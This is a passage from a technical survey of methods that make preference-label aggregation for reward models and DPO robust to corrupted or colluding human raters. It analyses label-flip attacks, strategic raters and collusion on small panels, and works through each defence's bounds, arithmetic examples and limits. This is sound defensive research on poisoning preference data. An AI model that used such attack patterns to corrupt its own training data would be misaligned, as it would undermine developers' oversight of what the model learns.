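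Qiao and Valiant prove that this rate is the best possible and give a method that achieves it. For binary labels, the method counts how many raters chose the longer answer 0 times, once, twice and so on. It then looks for a narrow range of honest rates that could have produced nearly the same counts. The proof applies only when fewer than 1 in 900 raters are corrupted, which in MultiPref would be less than one rater. Qiao and Valiant say this limit can be relaxed slightly.

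Their method also becomes very slow when there are many possible answers, which isn't a problem for binary labels. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) gave faster algorithms with nearly the same accuracy. Jain and Orlitsky then extended the theory to corruption of up to 40% and to many more kinds of data. Their method discards suspicious batches whole, keeps nearly all the honest ones, and takes a plain average of the rest. Its error is at most of order ε√(ln(1/ε)/m).

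Chen, Li and Moitra (2020) explain in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* how such a filter finds the suspicious batches. It compares the spread of the batches with the spread expected from chance alone. If the excess is large, the filter gives less weight to the batches that contribute most to the excess, then checks again. If four of the 189 raters in the MultiPref example always chose the shorter answer, the variance between raters would be about eight times what chance would produce, and those four would account for nearly all of the excess.

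A plain median of the raters' averages also works well. The four corrupted raters lower the overall average by 1.3 points but the median by only about 0.1. With nine blocks of 21 raters, the average error under an unlimited attack would be about 0.8 points. When each person gives hundreds of labels, their average is already close to bell-shaped, so there is less reason to combine people into larger blocks. The exception is when tastes are lopsided because a few people hold extreme preferences.

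Corrupted raters are harder to detect when honest raters differ. If ρ is 0.05, the variance between honest raters is 12.2 times what chance would produce (this ratio is the design effect). That excess is larger than the one the four corrupted raters created. Honest rates then have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a corrupted rater's rate can be much further from 60% without standing out.

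The theory includes honest differences as a separate term. Let η now be the largest gap between any honest rater's true rate and the rate for the whole population. As Jain and Orlitsky state the limit, no method can guarantee an error below

η + ε/(2√(2m)).

At 5% corruption, the second term is 0.12 points with 225 labels per rater, while the corresponding limit with one label per rater is 2.5 points. But if honest raters may differ from the population by 3 points, the limit is 3.12 points however well the method handles corruption. This is a worst case, since the definition allows all honest raters to differ in the same direction.

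Karimireddy and colleagues prove a limit on accuracy for the milder case in which honest differences cancel out. No method can always tell whether an unusual source is corrupted or holds valuable data that no one else has. If a fraction ε of sources is corrupted and the honest ones differ with a standard deviation of ζ, the unavoidable error is of order ζ√ε. For honest rates with a standard deviation of 11 points and 5% corruption, that is roughly 2.5 points, ignoring constant factors. Collecting more labels from each rater doesn't reduce this error, because the extra labels only measure each person's taste more precisely.

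## Can a median be taken over reward models instead of scores?

Most blocks have no label for any given pair of answers, but a reward model trained on a block's labels can still score that pair. An analyst could fit a separate reward model to each block, then take the median of the models' parameters or of the scores they give an answer. A third option is to train a single model by measuring its loss (error) on each block and updating it using only the block with the median loss.

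### One reward model per rater

The closest published method is the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues proposed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of parameters that makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each rater is a block of one. The method describes every answer by d numerical features, such as length or politeness, and assumes that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of them. With n raters who each give m labels (the paper writes k and n), it works as follows:

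1. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to each rater's labels to estimate that rater's weights.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weights that the labels can't rule out. Its radius is about √((d + ln(n/δ))/m), and it is wider for features that the rater's comparisons hardly tested.
3. Pick one set of weights from each confidence set and take the median of each weight separately. Collect every median that can arise this way.
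4. Score each policy, meaning each way of answering prompts, by its average reward under the least favorable of these medians. Return the policy with the best score.

The goal is a strategyproof method, in which no rater can get a result they like better by labeling dishonestly, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for combining people's preferences are not strategyproof. They also prove that one dishonest rater can ruin the result of the method that maximizes average reward.

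To put numbers on their construction, suppose ten honest raters each give a weight of 0.1 to the first of three features and ignore the rest. An eleventh rater cares only about the second feature, with a weight of 1. Answer A has features (0.9999, 0, 0) and answer B has (0, 0.01, 0.99995). The total reward is about 1 for A and 0.01 for B, so A should win. But if the eleventh rater labels as though only the third feature mattered, with a weight of 1, B's apparent total is 0.99995, which narrowly beats A's 0.9999. Choosing B instead of A lowers the true total reward by 99%.

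The median weights are 0.1, 0 and 0, so a median would still select A. The attack also depends on the honest raters having weak preferences. Their combined weight on the first feature equals the largest weight one person may report.

### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any fully strategyproof method can lose a share (n − 1)/n of the achievable welfare, where n is the number of raters and welfare is their average reward. This potential loss is 80% with five raters and 99.5% with 189, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce it.

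The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. A deterministic voting rule that can select any of three or more options is strategyproof only if it always picks the favorite of one voter, the dictator. Suppose the dictator values A at 1 and B at just under 1, while everyone else values B at 1 and A at 0. The rule picks A, with an average reward of 1/n, although B would give nearly 1. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't avoid the problem. If every rater has a different favorite and they all share a close second choice, a random dictator almost never picks the option that would please everyone.

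The Pessimistic Median of MLEs avoids this worst case because it allows raters a small gain from lying and restricts the available policies. The gain is at most a constant times κ√((d + ln(n/δ))/m), which shrinks as each rater gives more labels. The factor κ is large if the rater's comparisons leave some feature poorly tested.

The restriction on policies, called the hyperrectangle condition, is that the average features they can achieve must fill a box, so that a developer can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative. With an odd number of raters and exact estimates, the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. A rater gains nothing by exaggerating a weight, because changing it from 0.1 to 1 doesn't change its sign.

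Real features rarely behave this way. More detailed answers tend to be longer, so a policy often has to trade detail against brevity. The sizes of the weights then matter again, and exaggeration might too. The assumption of linear rewards is also restrictive. It can hold when the features are fixed and only a final layer is trained, but not when a large network is trained separately on each rater's labels, because the same parameter may have different functions in different networks.

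### How close the result is to the best policy

If all raters are honest, the method's shortfall in welfare is at most of the order

√(d/n) + n√(d/m),

leaving out logarithms, constants and how well the data cover the best policy. The first term allows for the gap between the median and the mean, and the second for errors in estimating each rater's weights. The same bound holds if raters follow a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. It has no term for a share ε of careless or malicious raters, and the result on incentives considers one liar at a time, not a coalition.

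The factor n in the second term makes the bound very weak. For MultiPref's 189 raters with 225 labels each, the term is 12.6 even with a single feature, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 3.6 million labels per rater. The factor arises because the proof replaces the true weights with the estimates one rater at a time and adds up the possible changes. It may be avoidable, since with one feature, if no estimate is off by more than 0.1, the median can't be off by more than 0.1, however many raters there are.

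The first term has a more serious problem, because it relies on a lemma that isn't true when opinion is lopsided. The lemma says that the median of the raters' weights approaches their mean as n grows, provided the weights are independent draws from a distribution with thin tails. Suppose 60% of raters give humor a weight of 0.2 and 40% give it −1. The mean is −0.28 and the median is 0.2, and adding more raters doesn't close the gap. If humor can range from −1 to 1, the best policy sets it to −1 and earns an average reward of 0.28. The policy based on the median sets it to 1 and earns −0.28. The proof wrongly treats the share of raters above the mean as well below one half, when here it is 60%. The claim that the method converges to the best policy therefore needs a further condition, such as symmetric opinion.

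Larger blocks would help. If an analyst averaged the weights of 21 raters in each block, the block averages would center on −0.28 with noise of 0.13. Only about 1% of blocks would have a positive average, so the median of nine blocks would almost certainly have the right sign. But each corrupted rater would then contaminate a block of 21 and could again shift that block's average further by exaggerating.

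Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, so the evidence for their method is entirely theoretical.

### Learning from the block with the median loss

Taking the median of losses avoids combining several models. Laforgue and colleagues, who used this approach in their iris experiment, developed it for tasks such as ranking, where a model learns by comparing objects in pairs. One false observation among 1,000 affects 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs. If the analyst splits the observations into 20 blocks of 50 and forms pairs only within blocks, that observation affects 49 pairs, all in the same block. Grouping labels by rater likewise keeps a corrupted rater's labels in one block. Laforgue and colleagues' algorithm makes a new random split at every training step, which helps keep the model from getting stuck in a poor solution.

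Laforgue and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most

8√2 × M × Γ(ε) × √((V(1 + ln n) + ln(1/δ))/n).

Here n is the number of observations, M is the largest possible loss on an honest pair, V measures the model's flexibility, and Γ(ε) grows with the share of outliers. Like the bound for the mean, this one holds only at very high confidence levels. For an error rate, where M is 1, that restriction keeps the bound above 64√ε for every permitted K. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one in 4,000 observations is corrupted.

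The median loss is also a crude test of whether a block is clean. Suppose a strategic rater reverses ten labels in a MultiPref block of 4,725, all on pairs where the model scores the better answer 2 points higher. Each reversal raises that label's loss by 2, so the block's average loss rises by only 0.004, and the algorithm could easily pick that block. The algorithm protects much better against raters whose labels are all wrong.

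### Obstacles to fitting a model per block

A small block may not have enough labels for a Bradley-Terry fit. If an answer wins all its comparisons, raising its score always makes the labels more probable, so no finite score is best. If two groups of answers are never compared with each other, the labels can't determine the gap between their scores. Preference datasets compare answers to the same prompt, so scores fitted separately to each answer couldn't be compared across prompts.

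Shared features provide that link, but large models have too many of them. Language models with 8 billion parameters commonly represent a text by 4,096 numbers. A MultiPref rater has only 225 labels, so some choice of weights on those numbers will almost certainly reproduce every label, and doubling the weights would improve the fit further. Even a block of 21 raters would cover only about 3,960 different pairs if assignment were random. The fit would still have no finite solution, because it would keep improving as the preferred response's lead grew on every unanimous pair.

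The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights or scores. Tournesol uses a mild one when it turns each user's comparisons into scores, and Hoang and colleagues explain that this guarantees a unique fit. If a user made only one comparison and moved the slider all the way to one side, the two videos' scores would be infinitely far apart without the penalty. With Tournesol's settings, they are 10 apart. But a penalty pulls every block's estimates toward zero, and the median doesn't remove an error that all blocks share.

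Reward models can share other errors. Wu found that a model trained with half its labels reversed, which makes them pure noise, still tended to give longer answers higher scores. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels. Models fitted to small, noisy blocks might all share this bias toward length.

The median of several vectors can also be defined in more than one way. Suppose three raters' weights are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each weight separately, is (0, 0, 0), representing a rater who cares about none of the features. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the three, is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The coordinate-wise median also depends on how the analyst defines the features. If one axis pointed equally toward all three vectors, every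 rater would have a weight of 0.58 on it, and so would the median. Laforgue and colleagues work with one-dimensional losses partly because multidimensional versions of the median of means are hard to compute. They note that the analysis of one fast version in effect covers only corruption of up to 0.33%.

Taking the median of scores avoids vectors but creates a different problem. The labels determine only differences between scores, so one block's model may score every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than another's. An analyst could take medians of differences instead, but these can form a cycle:

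| Model | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The median lead is 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 1 for C over A. No single set of scores can produce all three leads. Centering each model's scores on zero for every prompt avoids the cycle, but all three answers then tie in this example.

Finally, K reward models need more compute than one. If each needs as many training steps as a single model would, training takes K times as much compute. Even if each makes only one pass over its own block, every answer the language model writes during later training needs K scores. One shared network with K final layers would need less compute, but the shared part must then come from a model that wasn't trained on the suspect labels. Otherwise, the corrupted raters could affect every block through it.

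### Discounting single labels

Most research on corrupted preference data uses one model and reduces the effect of suspicious labels. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) divides these methods into those that assume the errors arise in a particular way and those that optimize for the worst case among many possible datasets.

R³M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues introduced in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024), belongs to the first group. It gives each label i its own correction δᵢ, so that the chance of the recorded choice becomes

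1 / (1 + exp(−(lead + δᵢ))),

where the lead is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A penalty of λ times the size of the correction keeps most corrections at zero. Training alternates between updating the reward model and setting

δᵢ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − lead, 0).

R³M limits, or clips, each label's influence on the reward model instead of its score. Suppose λ is 0.2 and a rater chose an answer that the reward model scores 2 points below the alternative. In ordinary training, the label's influence would be 0.88. R³M sets the correction to 3.39, which reduces the influence to 0.2, the value of λ.

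The same limit applies when honest raters disagree. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives A a lead of 0.41. With λ at 0.2, R³M gives A a lead of 1.87, which implies that 87% prefer A. R³M treats much of the honest minority's dissent as error. If colluders have given the wrong answer a narrow majority on a close pair, R³M widens that answer's lead.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M recovers the true rewards if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. However, the theorem sets the penalty so high that every correction is zero, which makes R³M identical to ordinary training. In the formula above, this penalty corresponds to λ = 1, where ln(1/λ − 1) is minus infinity. The theorem therefore shows that a few corrupted labels do limited harm to ordinary training, but it doesn't show that R³M improves on it.

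The evidence for R³M comes from experiments on three simulated robot tasks, in which Bukharin and colleagues generated labels from a known reward and corrupted them in several ways. R³M beat ordinary training in all but one of the 27 settings. In the harshest test, which reversed the clearest 25% of labels in each batch, both methods largely failed on a simulated running robot, which reached 21% of the performance possible with the true reward under R³M and 9% under ordinary training.

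They also trained Llama-2 7B on two human preference datasets without adding any errors, using direct preference optimization (DPO). Another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, compared the results with the model before preference training:

| Method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summarization |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO after filtering out suspicious labels | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R³M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

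R³M's gains over DPO are just over 4 points. With 800 test prompts, each gain is about 1.7 standard errors if the R³M and DPO results are independent, so the evidence is suggestive. R³M gave nonzero corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarization labels. These figures depend on λ and include honest disagreement, so they don't measure the share of corrupted labels.

### Later methods

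FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), estimates how likely each label is to be reversed. It bases the estimate on the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is, and the model's own scores. A label with a 50% chance of being reversed has no effect on training, and one with a higher chance counts as a preference for the other answer.

Xu and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated judgments, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. FA-DPO picked the better answer in 78.9% of test pairs, against 66.6% for the next best method and 65.0% for DPO. But they chose which labels to reverse with a formula based on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses to detect reversed labels, and colluders needn't follow such a pattern. The features are also the same whichever answer is listed first, so they can't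 represent a rule such as "always choose the shorter answer". The comparison didn't include R³M.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study deliberate label reversals in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. In a model with linear features, reversing a pair's label changes its gradient by a fixed amount, which grows with the difference between the two answers' features. The analyst can therefore calculate the potential damage before training, without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest potential damage, where K is the number of reversed labels to guard against, not the number of blocks. A softer version gives those pairs less weight.

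Trim-K's guarantee includes both the damage from reversed pairs that remain after trimming and the loss of honest pairs. When fully worked out, it is never better than the bound for ordinary DPO, because removing K honest pairs can distort training as much as reversing them. Trimming helps only if the removed pairs are similar to the rest or are the ones attackers targeted. In experiments on three datasets, Yang and colleagues found that trimming helped most when the reversed labels were concentrated on high-impact pairs.

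Other work allows for broader corruption. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025) let an attacker alter both the answers and the labels in a share ε of pairs. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they build a confidence set for the reward and choose the policy that does best in the worst case, but they fit one reward model to everyone's labels. *RoDiF* (2026), which trains models that choose actions, treats each label as ruling out all parameters that disagree with it. One false label can then rule out the correct parameters, so the method allows for some wrong labels without assuming how the errors arise.

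These methods judge labels or pairs rather than raters, so they ignore which false labels came from the same person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes an intermediate option in which each rater has a parameter for how closely their choices follow the underlying reward. This parameter is similar to the reliability scores that other researchers have estimated on MultiPref, and it has the same weakness against a rater who lies only occasionally.

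There appears to be no published test of the median of means on human preference data, whether over scores, reward models or losses. The most similar method may be COBRA, from 2025, which *SAFER* (2025) lists among filters based on rules of thumb or on several models. The experiments on R³M and FA-DPO did not compare them with a median over blocks, so there is no direct evidence on which approach works better against corrupted raters.

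## What goes wrong with few raters, bounded scores and lopsided opinion?

Most human preference datasets have only a few raters per pair and a short rating scale, and opinion on many pairs is far from symmetric. The theory behind the median of means is weakest under these conditions, and simple arithmetic shows several cases where the method can't help much.

### Three to five raters

The median of means needs at least three blocks to withstand one corrupted rater. With three raters, each block then holds one person, so the method is just the plain median, which on binary labels is a majority vote. A panel of five needs five blocks to withstand two corrupted raters, so it also reduces to the plain median.

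A panel of five could instead use three blocks, two with two raters and one with a single rater. Suppose four honest raters give −1, 1, 1 and 2, and a corrupted rater gives −3. The honest average is 0.75, so the second answer should win, and the plain median of all five labels is 1. But the training label depends on how the raters are shuffled into blocks. Of the 15 possible splits, the median of means favors the second answer in six, produces a tie in six, and favors the first answer in three.

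With binary labels, an answer also usually needs four of the five votes to win, rather than a simple majority. If three raters choose A, 12 of the 15 splits give an exact tie, because the median block contains one vote for each answer. If four choose A, A always wins.

The obvious remedy is to hire more raters for each pair. Nine blocks of five would take 45 raters per pair, or 1.8 million labels for the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. The dataset's three to five raters per pair come to between 121,000 and 202,000 labels. The developer would also pay for bad labels. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) explains that buyers of crowd work usually pay every rater regardless of the answer, since they may never learn which answer was correct. Pooling labels from many pairs costs far less, but it doesn't show which response raters prefer in any one pair.

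### When most of a pair's raters are corrupted

A median of three or five labels on a pair fails once most of that pair's raters are corrupted, however rare corrupted raters are in the whole pool. This doesn't happen often if the developer assigns raters at random. The table assumes 5% of a large pool is corrupted.

| Raters per pair | Labels needed for 10,000 pairs | Pairs with a corrupted majority |
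|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,000 | 73 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 12 |
| 7 | 70,000 | 2 |
| 9 | 90,000 | 0.3 |

Raters are rarely assigned at random from the whole pool, though. HelpSteer3-Preference needed raters who could read each prompt's language, and only 2.1% of its 8,063 multilingual pairs, about 170, were in Indonesian. A handful of colluding Indonesian speakers could be the majority of raters on many of those pairs while making up a negligible share of the more than 6,400 raters overall.

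A few corrupted raters can do more damage on platforms where people choose what to rate. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, prove that if each item has at most r honest raters, r + 1 corrupted raters who label everything wrongly can reverse every result. With five honest raters per item, six accounts are enough, even if the platform has thousands of honest users. The result holds for majority voting and for the standard method of estimating rater reliability, which starts from the majority's answers. Because the majority is wrong on every item, that method scores the six accounts as the reliable ones.

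A better aggregation rule can't fully avoid this problem if it uses only the labels. Suppose one honest rater and one corrupted rater judge the same items, and the corrupted rater reverses every label. The data would be identical if the true answers were reversed and the two raters had swapped roles. Any rule must return the same answers in both cases, so in one of them it gets at least half of the items wrong.

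Jagabathula and colleagues extend this argument to groups. If r honest raters label each item and never make mistakes, k corrupted raters can spoil at least

½ × ⌊k/r⌋

items, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With three honest raters per item, 60 corrupted raters can always spoil ten. That is not many, but the number grows quickly when the same people keep working together. If three honest raters share a set of 30 items, three corrupted raters can shadow them and spoil 15.

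This is a good reason to vary which raters work together. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) recommends assigning raters at random and shuffling the identifiers of raters and items, which makes it harder for raters to collude on chosen items while behaving normally on the rest. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020), which estimates raters' skill, also recommends some random assignment. Its guarantee is good when many raters have items in common, but when few do, even a small number of adversaries might skew the result. It therefore proposes having people rate some extra, randomly chosen items, but leaves testing this to later work. A drawback of random assignment is that raters may lack the expertise an item requires, such as the ability to read Indonesian or to program.

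Another repair uses each rater's record on other items. In the simpler of two methods from Jagabathula and colleagues, the raters on each side of a contested item share a penalty of 1 equally. On a 4–1 split, the lone dissenter gets the full penalty and the others get 0.25 each. A rater's score is their average penalty over all items. An honest rater whom colluders outvote on a few pairs still has a low average, so the analyst can remove the colluders and count again.

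On five public datasets, removing up to ten raters this way, or with a stricter variant, improved the accuracy of standard voting methods by 9.8% on average. Those tasks, such as judging whether a document is relevant to a topic, mostly have a right answer. Where the answer is subjective, the method treats majority opinion as the truth, so it penalizes people for holding unusual views. Jagabathula and colleagues give an example in which the simpler method mistakes all the careful adversaries for honest raters, but the stricter variant has a guarantee against such adversaries.

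The third option is to limit each rater's effect on each item, as Tournesol does. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method with such a limit can also guarantee to recover a preference shared by most of the sufficiently active raters.

### Bounded scores

More raters per item would solve the problems described so far, but not the next one. The earlier example had 100 raters, five of them corrupted, split into 11 blocks of about nine. With unbounded scores, the corrupted raters could shift the median of means by 0.42σ on average and the plain average by any amount.

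Now let scores run from −3 to 3, with σ at 2. This is a wide spread, close to the 2.16 that results if honest raters use all six grades of the HelpSteer3-Preference scale equally often. (Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.95, but it measures how the final labels vary from pair to pair, not how much raters differ on one pair.)

The five corrupted raters can shift the plain average by at most 0.30 points, the 6ε limit given earlier. The shift is that large when each gives 3 instead of an honest −3.

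In the median of means, the same five labels each raise one block's average by 6/9, or 0.67 points. The averages of honest blocks already vary with a standard deviation of 2/√9, which is also 0.67, so the five contaminated blocks overlap with the clean ones. The median therefore moves about as far as the average of all 11 blocks, which rises by 5 × 0.67/11, or 0.30 points. Using blocks gives no protection here and makes the estimate somewhat less precise, since the standard error on clean data is about 0.25 points, against 0.20 for the plain average.

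The general rule compares two quantities. One rater can push a block's average by at most range/B, and the block noise is σ/√B. Their ratio is

(range/B) / (σ/√B) = range / (σ√B).

When the ratio is 1 or less, a contaminated block is hard to distinguish from an unlucky honest one, and the median behaves like the average. When it is 3 or more, a contaminated block can lie well outside the honest ones, and the median gives protection because pushing that block even further has little effect on the result. If scores are unbounded, an attacker can make the ratio as large as they like.

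With a range of 6 and σ = 2, the ratio reaches 3 only if each block holds a single rater. If honest raters mostly agree and σ = 0.5, the ratio is at least 3 for blocks of up to 16 raters. The next table shows the average shift that five corrupted raters out of 100 cause, assuming they land in different blocks and honest block averages are roughly Gaussian.

| Honest raters | Corrupted raters give | Plain average | 11 blocks | 33 blocks |
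|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average 0, σ = 2 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Average 2, σ = 0.5 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Average 0, σ = 2 | no limit | no limit | 0.84 | 0.26 |

The median of means clearly beats the plain average in the second row, but the advantage hardly matters there, because honest raters agree that the second answer is better and a drop from 2 to 1.75 still leaves it ahead. The first row is a close call where a coalition could change the winner, and there the blocks are almost useless.

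The same is true of evenly split binary labels. Their range is 1 and σ is 0.5, so the ratio is 2/√B, which is below 1 with as few as five raters per block.

When each rater gives one binary label, no other way of combining the labels can beat the plain average by more than a constant factor. Qiao and Valiant show that the best possible error with m labels per rater is of order ε/√m. With one label each, that is of order ε, and corrupted raters can't move the plain average by more than ε.

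Collecting more labels from each rater does help if the analyst wants a figure that covers many pairs. The average of 25 independent labels has a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 2, while a corrupted rater's average can still lie anywhere from −3 to 3. In a block of nine raters, the largest shift that one corrupted rater can cause in the block's mean therefore rises from 1 to 5 standard deviations of that mean. This takes 25 times as many labels, or far fewer raters for the same money. Correlation between a rater's labels makes the gain smaller in practice.

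### Lopsided opinion

Bounded scores remove the benefit of dividing raters into blocks, but lopsided opinion can make the median of means wrong even with no corrupted raters. Suppose 10% of people prefer answer B, and the analyst wants to estimate that share. The probability that a block of five raters includes no one who prefers B is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With many blocks, most block averages are therefore 0, and so is their median. The estimate leaves out a tenth of the population, which is a question of fairness as well as accuracy.

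Larger blocks don't simply bring the estimate closer to 10%:

| Raters per block | Blocks with no vote for B | Median of many block averages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0 |
| 6 | 53% | 0 |
| 7 | 48% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 35% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 19% | 6.3% |
| 17 | 17% | 11.8% |

The jumps occur because a block of seven raters can only average 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on. Adding a seventh rater brings the share of blocks with no vote for B just below one half, so the median rises from 0 to 1/7.

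The number of votes for B in a block follows a binomial distribution, and its median is always one of the two whole numbers on either side of its mean, a standard fact that *On the optimality of the uniform random strategy* (2017) uses in a proof. This limits the error, because the typical block average can differ from the true share by at most one divided by the block size. When the mean is itself a whole number, the median equals it, as Dmitriev and Zhukovskii (2018) note in *On monotonicity of Ramanujan function for binomial random variables*, which is why blocks of ten give exactly 10%. But an analyst can't choose such a block size without already knowing the true share.

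The size of the error matters if a reward model learns from the estimate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 10% share for B gives A a lead of 2.20. An estimate of 14.3% reduces this lead to 1.79, and an estimate of 0 makes it infinite.

Graded labels can even change sides. Suppose 70% of raters give 1, a slight preference for the second answer, and 30% give −3, a strong preference for the first. The mean is −0.2. With many blocks, the estimate depends on their size:

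- one rater per block gives 1
- five raters per block give 0.2
- seven raters per block give −0.14
- ten raters per block give −0.2

An analyst who chose blocks of five would train the model to prefer the second answer, and one who chose blocks of seven would train it to prefer the first. Nobody in this example is dishonest. (Whether a few strong preferences should outweigh many weak ones is a separate matter, but an analyst who wants the mean has decided that they may.)

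Small blocks can also exaggerate an attack. If 5% of raters are colluders who always vote for B, and 10% of the rest prefer B as before, the plain average rises from 10% to 14.5%. With blocks of five, the share of blocks with no vote for B falls from 59% to 46%, so the median of the block averages jumps from 0 to 20%.

Larger blocks are the natural repair, since their averages are more symmetric. The bound in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* has a separate term for this bias,

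1.43 × σ × (ρ/σ³) / B,

where ρ is again the average cubed distance from the mean. For a 10% minority, σ is 0.3 and the term comes to 1.17/B, close to the 1/B from the binomial argument. It applies only to blocks of at least 16 in this case, and there it allows for a bias of 7.3 points when the true one is 3.8.

But larger blocks withstand fewer corrupted raters. To guarantee a bias of at most one percentage point, the analyst needs blocks of 100, which are safe only if fewer than 0.5% of raters are corrupted. The same trade-off between bias and resistance to corruption produces the ε^(2/3) floor for light-tailed scores, which de Juan and Mazuelas trace to asymmetry.

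With binary labels, median-of-means can add more error than the corruption it is meant to guard against. At 5% corruption, blocks must hold fewer than ten raters. Suppose they hold nine, and 17.5% of raters prefer B. Even with no corruption, the median of many block averages is then 11.1%, which is 6.4 points too low. Corrupting 5% of raters could move the plain average by at most 5 points.

### Taking the medians first

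Another method reverses the two steps, taking the median within each block and then averaging the medians. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) uses this "mean of medians" in a system that learns from users' clicks which items to recommend, where some of the clicks come from bots. A click, like a binary preference label, is either 0 or 1.

The median of means needs most blocks to be clean, so its blocks must be small. The mean of medians tolerates corrupted labels in every block but needs an honest majority in each, because one bad median shifts the final average. Its blocks must therefore be large enough that corrupted labels are very unlikely to form a majority in any of them.

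For an item with s clicks, the proof sets the block size to

b = α ln(s), with α above 15,

rounded up and adjusted to an odd number. It also requires s to be at least ten times the number of corrupted clicks, which limits corruption to 10%. Every block then has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − 1/s³. (The main text uses the same formula for the number of blocks instead of their size, but the proof depends on the size.)

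The median of a binary block is its majority vote, so the average of the medians estimates how often a block votes for A, not how many people do. If a share p of people prefer A, a block of b does so with probability

q_b(p) = the chance that at least (b + 1)/2 of b independent raters choose A.

For blocks of five, the majority vote changes the shares as follows:

| True share preferring A | Share of blocks preferring A |
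|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

The second column rises whenever the first does, so with enough blocks the ranking of answers stays the same, but the distances between them change. The step from 60% to 70% becomes 16 points, while the step from 80% to 90% becomes five.

Ghaffari and colleagues correct for this by reading the table in reverse. If 68% of blocks prefer A, they estimate that 60% of raters do. They need this step because earlier uses of the mean of medians assumed symmetric data, for which the median and the mean are equal.

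The correction multiplies any error in the average of the medians by 1/q_b′(p), where q_b′ is the slope of the curve. With blocks of five, this halves the error near 50% but quadruples it at 90%. The proof requires much larger blocks. For 1,000 labels, the block size b is about 105, which leaves nine blocks, and at a true share of 70% the multiplier is about 1,000. An answer that 70% of people prefer and one that 90% prefer will both almost certainly win all nine blocks, so the method cannot rank one above the other.

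The algorithm returns the plain average when an item has fewer labels than b, which happens below about 62 labels per item. On a preference dataset with three to five raters per pair, it would therefore never take a median.

The proof also has a gap. It treats the median of any block with an honest majority as if every click in the block were honest, but on binary data a corrupted minority can still tip a close vote. Suppose 55% of honest raters prefer A, and 10% of all raters are corrupted and always vote for B. A's share falls to 49.5%. Nearly every block of 105 has about 95 honest raters, but slightly more than half of the blocks vote for B. The correction then turns the average of the medians back into 49.5%, the same as the plain average. If corrupted labels are spread at random, the mean of medians protects binary data no better than an ordinary average.

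The experimental results look much better than this suggests. Ghaffari and colleagues derived click probabilities from ratings of restaurants, films and musicians, simulated 40,000 rounds of recommendations, and reversed all the clicks in up to 25% of rounds, starting with the earliest. Their method lost the fewest clicks on restaurants and films at every corruption level from 5% up, and on musicians up to 15%. In one set of runs, its total loss was 97% lower than that of a similar algorithm that uses plain averages. But the full method also tries every item many times before using any estimate, and it runs several versions set for different amounts of corruption. Either feature would help against an attack that comes early and then stops, so we can't attribute the gain to the medians.

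The reversed order, averaging the block medians, makes more sense for scores with a wide range. If a few raters in each block enter 300 on a ten-point question, the block medians barely change, while nearly every block's average becomes far too high. However, this method has the plain median's usual bias on skewed scores, and averaging more blocks doesn't remove it.

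## Can the median tell a manipulator from an honest minority?

The median of means can't treat an honest minority differently from a coalition of manipulators when both submit the same labels. With blocks of five raters, the estimate completely excluded an honest 10% minority, and it would have excluded a 10% coalition of manipulators too. With blocks of ten, it would have counted either group in full.

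### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose 1,000 people label one pair of answers, and 480 choose A while 520 choose B. If everyone is honest, B should win. If 100 of the people who chose B are manipulators, the other 900 prefer A by 480 to 420, so A should win. A rule that uses only the labels can't be right in both cases. Knowing that exactly 10% of raters are corrupted isn't enough to determine the winner, since all 100 manipulators might have chosen A. Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the 48–52 split.

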